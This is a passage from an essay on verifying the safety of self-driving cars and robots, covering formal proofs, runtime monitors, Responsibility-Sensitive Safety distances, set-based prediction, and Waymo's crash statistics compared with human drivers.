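Both assumptions are doubtful. Drivers do sometimes accelerate when it is unsafe, and a cruise control can reach the speed limit without the driver's help. To show the danger, Ferrando and colleagues changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property no longer held in general, but the checker could still prove it under the assumptions. In a simulator, a driver could cause a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged the broken assumption as the driver accelerated, taking only about half a millisecond per event. The car would also need a way to respond, because logging an error doesn't prevent a crash.

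### A proof about a moving robot

Inputs like "the driver is accelerating" are either true or false, but whether a robot stops in time depends on speeds and distances that change continuously. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, handle both with a hybrid program, which combines computer instructions with differential equations. In outline, their program for a wheeled robot among moving obstacles is

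( obstacle ; robot ; motion )*

The semicolons mean "then", and the star means "repeat any number of times". In each round:

- the obstacle takes any direction and any speed up to V;
- the robot brakes at rate b, stays put if it has already stopped, or accelerates at rate A along a new curve, but only if every obstacle is far enough away;
- everything moves according to the equations of motion for at most ε seconds.

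The property they proved for this nondeterministic model is

at rest → [ ( obstacle ; robot ; motion )* ] ( v ≠ 0 → distance > 0 )

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the robot starts at rest, it never touches an obstacle while moving. Robotics researchers call this passive safety, because something may still run into the robot after it has stopped.

"Far enough away" means farther than

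v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

In the worst case, the robot accelerates for ε seconds before it can react, then brakes while the obstacle heads straight for it. The term v²/2b is the braking distance from the current speed, and V·v/b is how far the obstacle travels during that braking. The last term covers the delay, including the extra speed the robot gains during it. For the shuttle at its top speed of 10, A is 0, b is 5, V is 1.5 and ε is 0.5. The formula gives 10 + 3 + 5.75 = 18.75 metres, which matches the hand calculation. But the robot proof also covers curved paths, any number of rounds and every value of the constants.

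The proof, like many proofs about loops, relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every round of the loop. Here the invariant is that a moving robot is more than v²/2b + V·v/b from any obstacle. People had to supply the invariants, but the theorem prover KeYmaera carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. Most of the remaining steps were simple arithmetic.

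The prover didn't check the paper's table for moving obstacles, which contains a wrong distance. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with A, b and V all equal to 1 and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the formula requires 1.70 metres. The table gives 0.61 metres, the correct distance for a stationary obstacle. The error doesn't affect the theorem, but an engineer who used that figure would build an unsafe robot.

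The proof also restricts what the robot may do. The same robot may travel at 1.48 metres per second when the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away and can't move. If the obstacle could move at 1 metre per second, the limit falls to 0.77 metres per second, and at a distance of 25 centimetres it falls to 0.12. Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that a robot can get through an intersection, but they had to assume that the other vehicle never stops there.

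### Turning the proof into a monitor

These theorems apply to a real robot only while it behaves like the model, as Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex*. Their method derives a runtime monitor from the model, with a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions.

It would be simplest to monitor the safety property, but a monitor that reports a collision is no use. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, because once it is false the proof no longer guarantees that braking will work. ModelPlex instead takes two successive measurements and tests whether any run of the model leads from one to the other. In symbols, the condition is

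⟨ model ⟩ ( x = x⁺ )

where x stands for the robot's position, speed and so on, x⁺ for their values at the later measurement, and the angle brackets for "some run ends with". The robot couldn't test this directly in a fraction of a second, because the model contains differential equations and endless choices. A theorem prover therefore reduces it beforehand to ordinary arithmetic, and the robot only has to insert its measurements.

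For the robot's decisions, the arithmetic comes to roughly this. The obstacle must be moving no faster than V, and the command must be one of the following:

- brake at rate b and change nothing else;
- stay put, if the speed is zero;
- accelerate at a rate between −b and A along a curve that fits the current speed, if the obstacle is farther away than the safe distance.

Suppose the shuttle's planning software commands it to keep its speed of 10 metres per second with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. The monitor rejects the command because any command other than braking or staying put requires 18.75 metres. The shuttle then brakes fully, which the model allows at any time. If the shuttle has complied with the monitor so far and its brakes work as the model assumes, the invariant guarantees that it has room to stop.

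Mitsch and Platzer call this a controller monitor, because it checks commands before they reach the motors. They add a model monitor, which checks afterwards whether the machine moved as the equations predict, and a prediction monitor, which checks whether the next round could become unsafe if the physics differed from the model by a stated amount. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares their method, ModelPlex, with Simplex, a 1990s design that also switches to a backup controller. Simplex monitors only the controls, whereas ModelPlex also monitors the physics and includes a proof that its monitors are correct.

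Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (*VeriPhy*, 2018) extended the proof from the model to the program that runs on the robot, and tried the approach on ordinary robotics hardware. The proof does not establish that the physical environment matches the model, so their monitors check this during operation.

A model monitor can detect weak braking without a complete list of what could cause it, because it measures the shuttle slowing down less than it should, whether the cause is ice, oil or worn pads. This is a strong reply to the argument that validation needs such a list.

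### Departures that come too late or leave no trace

The monitor also has to detect a false assumption while the fallback can still prevent a collision. On the icy street, full braking slows the shuttle by only 2 metres per second each second. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead when braking becomes due, the shuttle is 15 metres away when it starts to brake after the half-second delay. A tenth of a second later, its speed should be at most 9.5 metres per second, but it is 9.8. With an accurate speed sensor, the monitor detects the problem almost immediately. But the fallback is to brake, which the shuttle is already doing, so it still hits the pedestrian.

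The shuttle would have needed to know about the ice earlier, for example from braking hard at its previous stop. The computer could then have used 2 instead of 5 for b. Mitsch and colleagues suggest using the braking power available on the current terrain, and this wouldn't require a new proof because the theorem holds for every value of b. With a sensor range of 20 metres, the formula would limit the shuttle to a steady 6.6 metres per second, or 24 km/h, which could still be too fast if the next patch of street were icier.

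The prediction monitor is meant to act before a departure from the model becomes dangerous, but it needs a limit on how far the real machine can depart. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible without one. Such a limit is another domain assumption, though weaker than assuming the model is exact. For the shuttle, the limit would have to cover the difference between 5 and 2, so the shuttle would always drive as if the street were icy.

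Stopping suits a slow robot in a corridor, but it can be the more dangerous choice, as with the shuttle on the railway crossing. A drone has to keep flying or land somewhere. Mitsch and colleagues address part of the problem with a stricter property, which requires the robot to also leave others enough room to brake. The proof then depends on assumptions about other people's brakes and reaction times.

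Some departures from the assumptions don't show up in the measurements. If the shuttle's sensor misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, its readings are the same as for an empty street, so the monitor can't detect the miss. At Warsaw, the strut and wheel signals were consistent with an aircraft still in the air, so a monitor that read only those signals would have reported no fault for nine seconds. A different kind of sensor may reveal the problem, unless both sensors fail in the same conditions.

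*ModelPlex* assumes that sensors can measure the relevant quantities, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines that can observe only part of their state. For blind spots, Mitsch and colleagues prove a weaker property. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, and if it does so, it isn't held responsible for a collision with something from outside that area. This is sensible behaviour around parked vans, but the property again concerns responsibility rather than outcomes, since a child who runs out from behind a van may still be hit.

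Monitors are especially useful for controllers that nobody can verify directly, such as large neural networks. ModelPlex checks commands without examining the software that produces them, so it works the same way for hand-written and learned controllers. The monitor and backup controller in Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA have the same advantage.

Learned perception is harder to protect than learned control. The monitor's condition includes the obstacle's position, which in a self-driving car usually comes from a neural network that interprets camera, radar or laser data. If the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, both the planner and the monitor use the wrong result. A car that turns camera images directly into steering commands may never compute an obstacle's position. Its designers would have to add a separate perception system for the monitor, and the safety proof would then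 depend on that system detecting the pedestrian.

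## The case for fixed assumptions about other road users

Even with perfect perception, a car has to allow for what other drivers might do next. The robot that Mitsch and colleagues proved safe allowed for obstacles that could turn towards it at any moment, which would be far too cautious on a motorway. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), takes half a second to react and can brake at 5.9 m/s² (0.6 g). If any other car might drive straight at it at the same speed, their formula requires it to stay 184 metres from every other car, including those in the next lane. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) makes a similar point about dense traffic, where a car that assumes every other driver wants to hit it would expect a collision every few seconds.

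Human drivers know that the car ahead may brake hard, but they don't expect it to reverse towards them at full speed. Engineers could write such expectations down as fixed limits and prove that a self-driving car is safe as long as everyone else stays within them. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed as an industry-wide standard in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

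### From "never in an accident" to "never the cause"

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that the car never causes an accident and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not require that it is never in an accident. A car surrounded by other vehicles in the middle lane of a motorway cannot avoid a crash if they all close in, and a rule against getting into that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

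This is a weaker requirement, and the shuttle's residents might not accept it, because they asked for nobody to be hit. It also needs a definition of "cause". RSS takes one from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case. RSS is one mathematical interpretation, built on five common-sense rules:

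- stay far enough back not to hit the vehicle ahead;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on right of way if another driver fails to give it;
- take care where the view is limited;
- avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The interpretation had to match people's sense of who is at fault and let the car drive briskly enough not to block traffic. It also had to be checkable without tracing "butterfly effects", in which an innocent-looking action leads to an accident much later. Jilk thought that choosing good rules meant working back from consequences, and butterfly effects would make that hopeless.

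RSS does not require predicting where traffic will be in a minute, because it ensures that the car has a safe response available at every moment. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each rule as a condition on current positions and speeds, such as a minimum distance, paired with a "proper response", such as braking until the car stops. Someone has to prove that if the condition holds now and the car starts the response now, no collision follows. The car can drive freely while the condition holds, and it carries out the response when the condition is about to fail.

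For a single lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction. The car starts at a safe distance from the one in front. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car responds until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. It hits nothing in the meantime, and the same argument applies the next time.

On a wider road, the car can check every other vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its own acceleration. This works only because the responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for that vehicle and brake for the one in front.

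Two vehicles can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS calls a situation dangerous when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise. If one drifts until the sideways distance is also unsafe, both have to stop moving towards each other. If the drifting driver keeps drifting, they have broken the rule, but the other car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

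Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, no two cars collide. Their proof treats the desired behavior of other drivers as a domain assumption, much as the shuttle's proof did with pedestrians.

### The minimum following distance

The rule about the vehicle ahead leads to a formula. Suppose the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it ever does, at rate B. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, takes time ρ to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at rate a during that time, then brakes at no less than rate b.

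- During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ².
- By then its speed is v_r + a·ρ, so it needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b to stop.
- The front car moves forward v_f²/2B before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room.

The minimum distance is therefore

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this comes out negative.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, worked through an example in which both cars travel at 25 metres per second. The response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car may accelerate at 0.3 g. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, and the front car at no more than 1 g, the four terms are

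12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres

If the rear car may be on ice, where it can brake at only 0.05 g, the third term rises from 59.5 to 714.3 metres, and the minimum distance becomes 695.3 metres.

### What caution costs

Koopman and colleagues calculated the distance for many combinations of brakes and roads. Some of their results, in metres, are:

| Front car brakes at most at | Rear car brakes at least at 0.05 g | at 0.3 g | at 0.6 g |
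|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 g | 674.1 | 78.8 | 19.3 |
| 1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| no limit | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

A car that always kept 695.3 metres back would be safe in nearly all of these conditions, but hardly anyone would want to ride in it or drive behind it. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries 2,000 of them an hour with gaps of 40.5 metres, but about 130 with gaps of 695.3 metres. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other drivers would put up with such gaps on a warm summer day.

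The distance is so large because the formula assumes the front car can stop at 1 g while the rear car slides. If both braked at exactly 0.05 g, 90 metres would be enough. But cars on the same road can have very different grip. In snow, for example, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

Caution about the front car has a smaller effect. If the rear car assumes no limit on the front car's braking, it has to treat that car as already stationary. In the example, this raises the following distance from 40.5 to 72.4 metres, and the lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that too defensive for normal traffic. They want regulators to set the limits, because each limit determines what a driver may assume about others.

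According to the engineering standards body IEEE (2022), German rules let an automated vehicle assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², slightly above 1 g. The rules don't prevent that vehicle from slowing down faster. Koopman and colleagues point out that owners can fit better brakes or tyres, and that a car hitting a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes allow.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

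Koopman and colleagues found a flaw in the formula while modelling these cases. If the front car has poor brakes that manage at most 0.3 g, and the rear car can brake at 0.6 g, the original formula gives a negative number and so allows a gap of zero. The rear car needs 72 metres to stop and the front car needs 106, so by this calculation the rear car stops 34 metres behind the front car.

In between, the rear car would have to pass through the front car. During the half-second response time, the rear car accelerates to 26.5 metres per second while the front car slows to 23.5, which shortens the gap by 0.74 metres. The rear car then brakes harder than the front car, but it takes another second to match the front car's speed, and the gap shrinks by a further 1.47 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of at least 2.2 metres. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula adds a special case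 for a rear car that has better brakes and is still going faster than the front car when it starts to brake.

The original proof covers only two moments, the start and the point when both cars have stopped. That is enough if the rear car has the weaker brakes, because the gap is then smallest at one of those moments. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this condition in the proof but left it out of the statement they were proving. Hasuo includes it explicitly in his version and calls it "crucial".

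Koopman and colleagues derived the stopping distances themselves and got the same equation, so checking the algebra would not have exposed the mistake. Only the modelling showed the cars overlapping. The formula correctly gives the room the cars need to end up in the right order, but the requirement is that they never touch. A theorem prover would have caught the error if it had been set to check every moment of the braking, but it would have confirmed the formula if it had been set to check only the final positions.

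### Roads that break the assumptions

The corrected formula still assumes that each car brakes at a steady rate on a flat, straight road. Gravity works against the brakes when the road runs downhill. If tyre grip limits both cars' braking, a 10 per cent downhill gradient reduces each car's braking by about 0.1 g, to 0.5 g for the rear car and 0.9 g for the front car. The minimum distance then grows from 40.5 to about 49 metres. With a grip of only 0.05 g, neither car could stop on a downhill slope steeper than about 5 per cent, and no following distance would be safe.

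Tyres also have less grip left for braking in a bend, because they use some of it to turn the car. Brakes fade when they overheat, and a splash from a puddle can weaken them. Grip can also change during a stop, and Koopman and colleagues give the examples of a sudden freeze and a lorry that spilled its load of slime eels.

Other drivers can break the assumptions without braking. In a cut-in, a car moves over from the next lane and leaves too small a gap. In a cut-out, the car ahead swerves away and reveals a much slower one that is already too close. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly would usually be to blame, but that doesn't prevent the collision.

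In their worst example, two cars drive down into an icy valley, far apart. The front car slides through the bottom, up the other side and then back down. The rear car reaches the ice halfway down, can't stop, and hits the front car at the bottom. RSS has a separate formula for vehicles moving towards each other, but neither car could brake as it requires.

### Many small operating domains

Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, each with strict limits and its own proof. On a dry, flat road the car would keep 40.5 metres back, and where there might be ice it would use the limits for ice. They didn't want to replace the limits with probabilities, because that would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They also rejected limits that hold only most of the time, which in their view hide the problem.

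The small domains can differ in size. Engineers might define a narrow one for driving at 54 to 56 miles per hour on a dry, fairly flat dual carriageway, because cars spend so much time in those conditions. One broad domain could cover icy hills, where the car should be cautious anyway. If conditions fit none of these domains, the car would switch to a defensive domain and usually stop. A company could start with cars that stay below 20 km/h in most situations, and let them go faster as engineers validate more domains.

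The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified the domain it is in. Koopman and colleagues propose that the car combine measurements with prior expectations. Near freezing point, it would switch to an icy domain before crossing a bridge, even if it had detected no ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow down in case a child followed. They argue that without such judgements, a car that assumed there was a child behind every parked vehicle would cause permanent gridlock.

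They acknowledge that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". I think it helps, because it replaces an open-ended question about everything that affects braking with the narrower question of whether the car can brake at least as hard as its current domain assumes. The car can check this by braking now and then, and engineers can test each domain's worst case on a track.

But switching domains takes time, and the proof for the icy domain holds only if the car enters that domain with enough room. With a gap of 40.5 metres, a car would satisfy the formula for ice only if both cars had already slowed to about 17 km/h. The car therefore has to recognise ice well before reaching it. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching to future work.

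Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, proved one such switch safe. Their car has to pull over through other traffic and stop at a chosen place. It can do so safely if the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car falls back on the ordinary RSS rule, which still prevents a collision but doesn't guarantee that the car reaches the stopping place. The fallback has its own assumptions, including a limit on how hard the car in front brakes.

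### Predicting every lawful movement

RSS needs a separately proved rule for each kind of encounter. Hasuo admits that the number of encounters is huge, but argues that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow. Where no rule applies, the car's main controller operates on a best-effort basis, without a guarantee.

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) avoid this list by computing reachable sets. They begin with everything a road user could physically do. If a car can accelerate or brake at up to 8 metres per second every second in any direction, it may be up to 4 metres from its expected position after one second, and up to 36 metres after three. They then remove movements that an international road traffic convention forbids, such as reversing, driving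 in an oncoming lane or merging too close in front of someone, which leaves a set that contains every lawful movement. Because many people speed slightly, they allow speeds of up to 120 per cent of the limit.

The self-driving car may follow only a path that avoids all these sets and normally ends with the car stopped. It looks for a new path several times a second. If it can't find one, it continues on the last safe path and stops. It also adds "phantom" road users at the edge of its field of view, in case somebody is hidden there.

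If the designers of a car that uses set-based prediction forget a traffic rule, the sets become larger, so the car is more cautious than it needs to be but no less safe. This is an important advantage over RSS, because an RSS car has no guarantee in any kind of encounter its designers forgot. Forgetting a physical possibility is still dangerous with set-based prediction, because a movement outside the set can lead to a collision.

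Koschi and Althoff's formula for the distance between cars also has a separate case for when the car behind has better brakes, so it avoids the flaw in the original RSS formula.

In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, their real movements always stayed within the predicted sets. In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the software in a BMW on four drives along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. It made predictions at 29,818 planning steps, taking about a hundredth of a second on average. They could find a safe path in all but a few situations. In one of the exceptions, the map data didn't show that the BMW had right of way over an oncoming car.

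The software didn't steer the BMW on these drives because the authorities had not yet approved that. Instead, the researchers planned the paths afterwards from the recorded data. They treated the car's view as a clear rectangle reaching 100 metres lengthwise and 60 metres sideways, so the drives didn't test what happens when a parked van hides someone. In a separate test in a car park, the software did control a car, at only 2 metres per second. The car stopped for a pedestrian and set off again once the way was clear.

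The car's measurements sometimes violated the assumptions. The software assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, but it had to raise that limit for 5.8 per cent of 15,650 pedestrian observations, once to 6.8 metres per second. It had to raise the limit on speeding for 0.2 per cent of car observations. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors and gaps in the map, and the rest to road users who actually exceeded the limits.

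When someone breaks an assumption, the software drops or loosens it for that person. The predicted set then grows and leaves the car less room to drive, according to the web page for CommonRoad's prediction tool, *SPOT*. This is a sensible response to a pedestrian who is already running, but until a child starts to run, the car plans as if the child will go no faster than 2 metres per second.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the method on city traffic recorded in Munich. The simulated car followed only safe paths, even when its planning software was unaware of other traffic. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the checks cover the next three to six seconds and did not make the car drive worse. The goal was "legal safety", which means that the car doesn't cause accidents. *SanDRA*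 (2025) has since used set-based prediction to check driving decisions proposed by a language model. Its guarantee, too, covers only road users who keep to the assumed rules.

Koschi and Althoff expect the objection that nobody can restrict what other people do. They answer that a guarantee that assumes others obey traffic law is better than none, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. This answer is reasonable for a driver who changes lanes in front of the self-driving car, because drivers learn the rules and can lose their licences for breaking them, but it is less convincing for a small child who has never learned the rules.

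### A standard without numbers

IEEE standard 2846, published in April 2022, addresses which limits on other road users' behaviour a car may rely on. It lists the assumptions that developers must at least consider in common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching an intersection with a blocked view. When a car follows another vehicle, for instance, developers have to assume a maximum for how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate.

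The standard names the quantities that need limits but leaves the values to developers. A companion review of 30 documents gives them a wide range to choose from. One study in the review put the maximum walking speed at 1.8 metres per second, while others recorded running jaywalkers at up to 12.4. The standard also doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

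IEEE (2026) reports that in April 2025 the working group issued guidance on applying the standard, including methods for choosing the missing values, and in May 2026 it issued an amendment that covers more situations and road users. The eight companies with a vote include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye, which invented RSS.

Membership shows that these companies want a say in the assumptions, but not that their cars follow RSS or compute reachable sets. In a 2019 study funded by Intel, Mobileye's parent company, Koopman and colleagues reported that Mobileye's test fleet used RSS. Researchers still build on RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. *ScenePilot* (2026), which calls RSS "widely adopted", uses it to generate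 difficult traffic situations for testing self-driving software. The standard RSS distances were too cautious for that purpose, so *ScenePilot* uses shorter ones based on the vehicles' physical limits.

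## The case for judging by outcomes on the road

RSS and set-based prediction can show that a self-driving car won't be to blame for a collision, provided their assumptions about other people hold. Judging by outcomes requires neither those assumptions nor a definition of blame. If the requirement is that no pedestrian is struck, a company can put cars on the road, count the pedestrians they strike, and compare that with the number human drivers strike over the same distance.

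### Skipping the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had asked the guaranteed-safe researchers for a demonstration project, explains his doubts in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He isn't hostile to formal methods, and he maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use and that can also prove some facts about programs. He distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program, and reality. He thinks each gap between adjacent levels is a substantial difficulty.

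*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes bridging these gaps with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

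He also doubts that anyone can prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters. A proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the network as it runs. Runtime monitors partly address this problem because they check the network's commands, not its internals. They don't resolve the objection about the world model, because the limits they enforce come from such a model.

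A proof that moves a problem into its assumptions can still be progress. The shuttle's proof reduced the question of whether the shuttle would hit anyone to four assumptions, and engineers can check the one about braking in a day on a test track. But Hatfield-Dodds is right about the assumption that nobody steps out less than 20 metres ahead, which is as doubtful after the proof as it was before. Threat modelling has a similar weakness, since an analyst can forget about spilled oil as easily as the writer of a proof can.

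Measuring outcomes doesn't depend on anyone's list. The testing tool Hypothesis works in a comparable way, skipping the specification and feeding a program large numbers of random inputs to find one that breaks a property. On the road, traffic supplies the inputs, and the property is the requirement. A collision counts whatever caused it, and each cause counts as often as it occurs. The test also covers the maintenance crew and the control room staff. In the terms of W, S ⊢ R, it checks R without anyone having to write down W. This is the strongest reply to Jilk so far, because testing on the street doesn't require a complete model of it.

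The drawback is that counting outcomes can only show that something happens less often than a certain rate, not that it never happens. For rare events, even showing this limit takes a long time.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet has a probability F of a failure in any one mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. If this is as low as 5 per cent and the fleet manages it anyway, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than F. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

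n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit of 3/N for errors in a world model.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule of three to road deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in seven years.

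Real fleets do have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20 per cent. The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so this takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive.

The safer a fleet is than human drivers, the fewer miles it takes to demonstrate the difference. If the fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent lower, the researchers' formula gives about 5 billion miles, and even then the test would succeed only about half the time. If the rate is 80 per cent lower, the fleet has a 55 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, which would be enough to show that it is safer.

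Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars go on sale. They were right about test fleets, but one company has since driven the distance needed by carrying passengers.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

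| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85) |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (85–97) |

Most of the counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from the counts as if the human rate were known exactly, so they are somewhat too narrow.

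The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, it also adjusts for the 32 per cent of crashes that people don't report to the police. It counts its own cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious Waymo crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

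These are a company's figures about itself, though the crash reports behind them are public and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provides an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with the crashes that all operators of highly automated cars had to report between 2021 and 2024. These included scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers read the description of each crash and kept only those for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, which were 22 per cent of 736 crashes.

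Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81 per cent lower, with an interval from 68 to 89 per cent. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often.

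The estimates are less precise for the smaller categories. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian, which gives a ratio of 0.24 with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. It had three with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. These data alone don't show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers for pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's longer record does show a clear reduction in injuries to both groups.

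Estimates of the human crash rate depend heavily on the comparison group. Waymo puts the rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the dense streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. The two analyses also count Waymo's crashes differently, and they find reductions in injuries of 90 and 76 per cent respectively. Combining the human rate from one analysis with the count of Waymo crashes from the other could give a very different result.

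Both analyses use ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this benchmark doesn't make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

Driverless cars are also often empty, which complicates comparisons of injuries. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared fairly severe crashes involving driverless cars with those involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. Among the driverless crashes, the figure was 44 per cent when the car was carrying someone and 14 per cent when it was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human crashes. That matters for claims about injuries,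 but it can't explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

### What the record can't yet show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is about twice Kalra and Paddock's rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence that Waymo was safer.

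At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It does report three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, though this count leaves out crashes for which Waymo hasn't obtained a police report. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one or no fatal crashes less than 2 per cent of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence of an improvement. If all three crashes were fatal, it would remain unclear whether Waymo is safer, because such a fleet would have three or fewer 15 per cent of the time.

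This calculation is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities. Later crashes will also change the count. In August 2026 a Waymo car was involved in a fatal crash in Dallas, which Alvarez (2026) reported under the headline *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. A count of outcomes must still include this crash, just as it includes crashes that human drivers didn't cause.

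The record also provides more evidence about serious injuries than about deaths, and a low rate of serious injuries doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths. A fleet could avoid ordinary collisions very well but have a rare fault that kills people when it occurs. Waymo combines serious injuries and deaths into one category partly so that such a fleet wouldn't look safer than it is, but the fault can't show up in the combined number until it has killed someone.

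### New software and new roads

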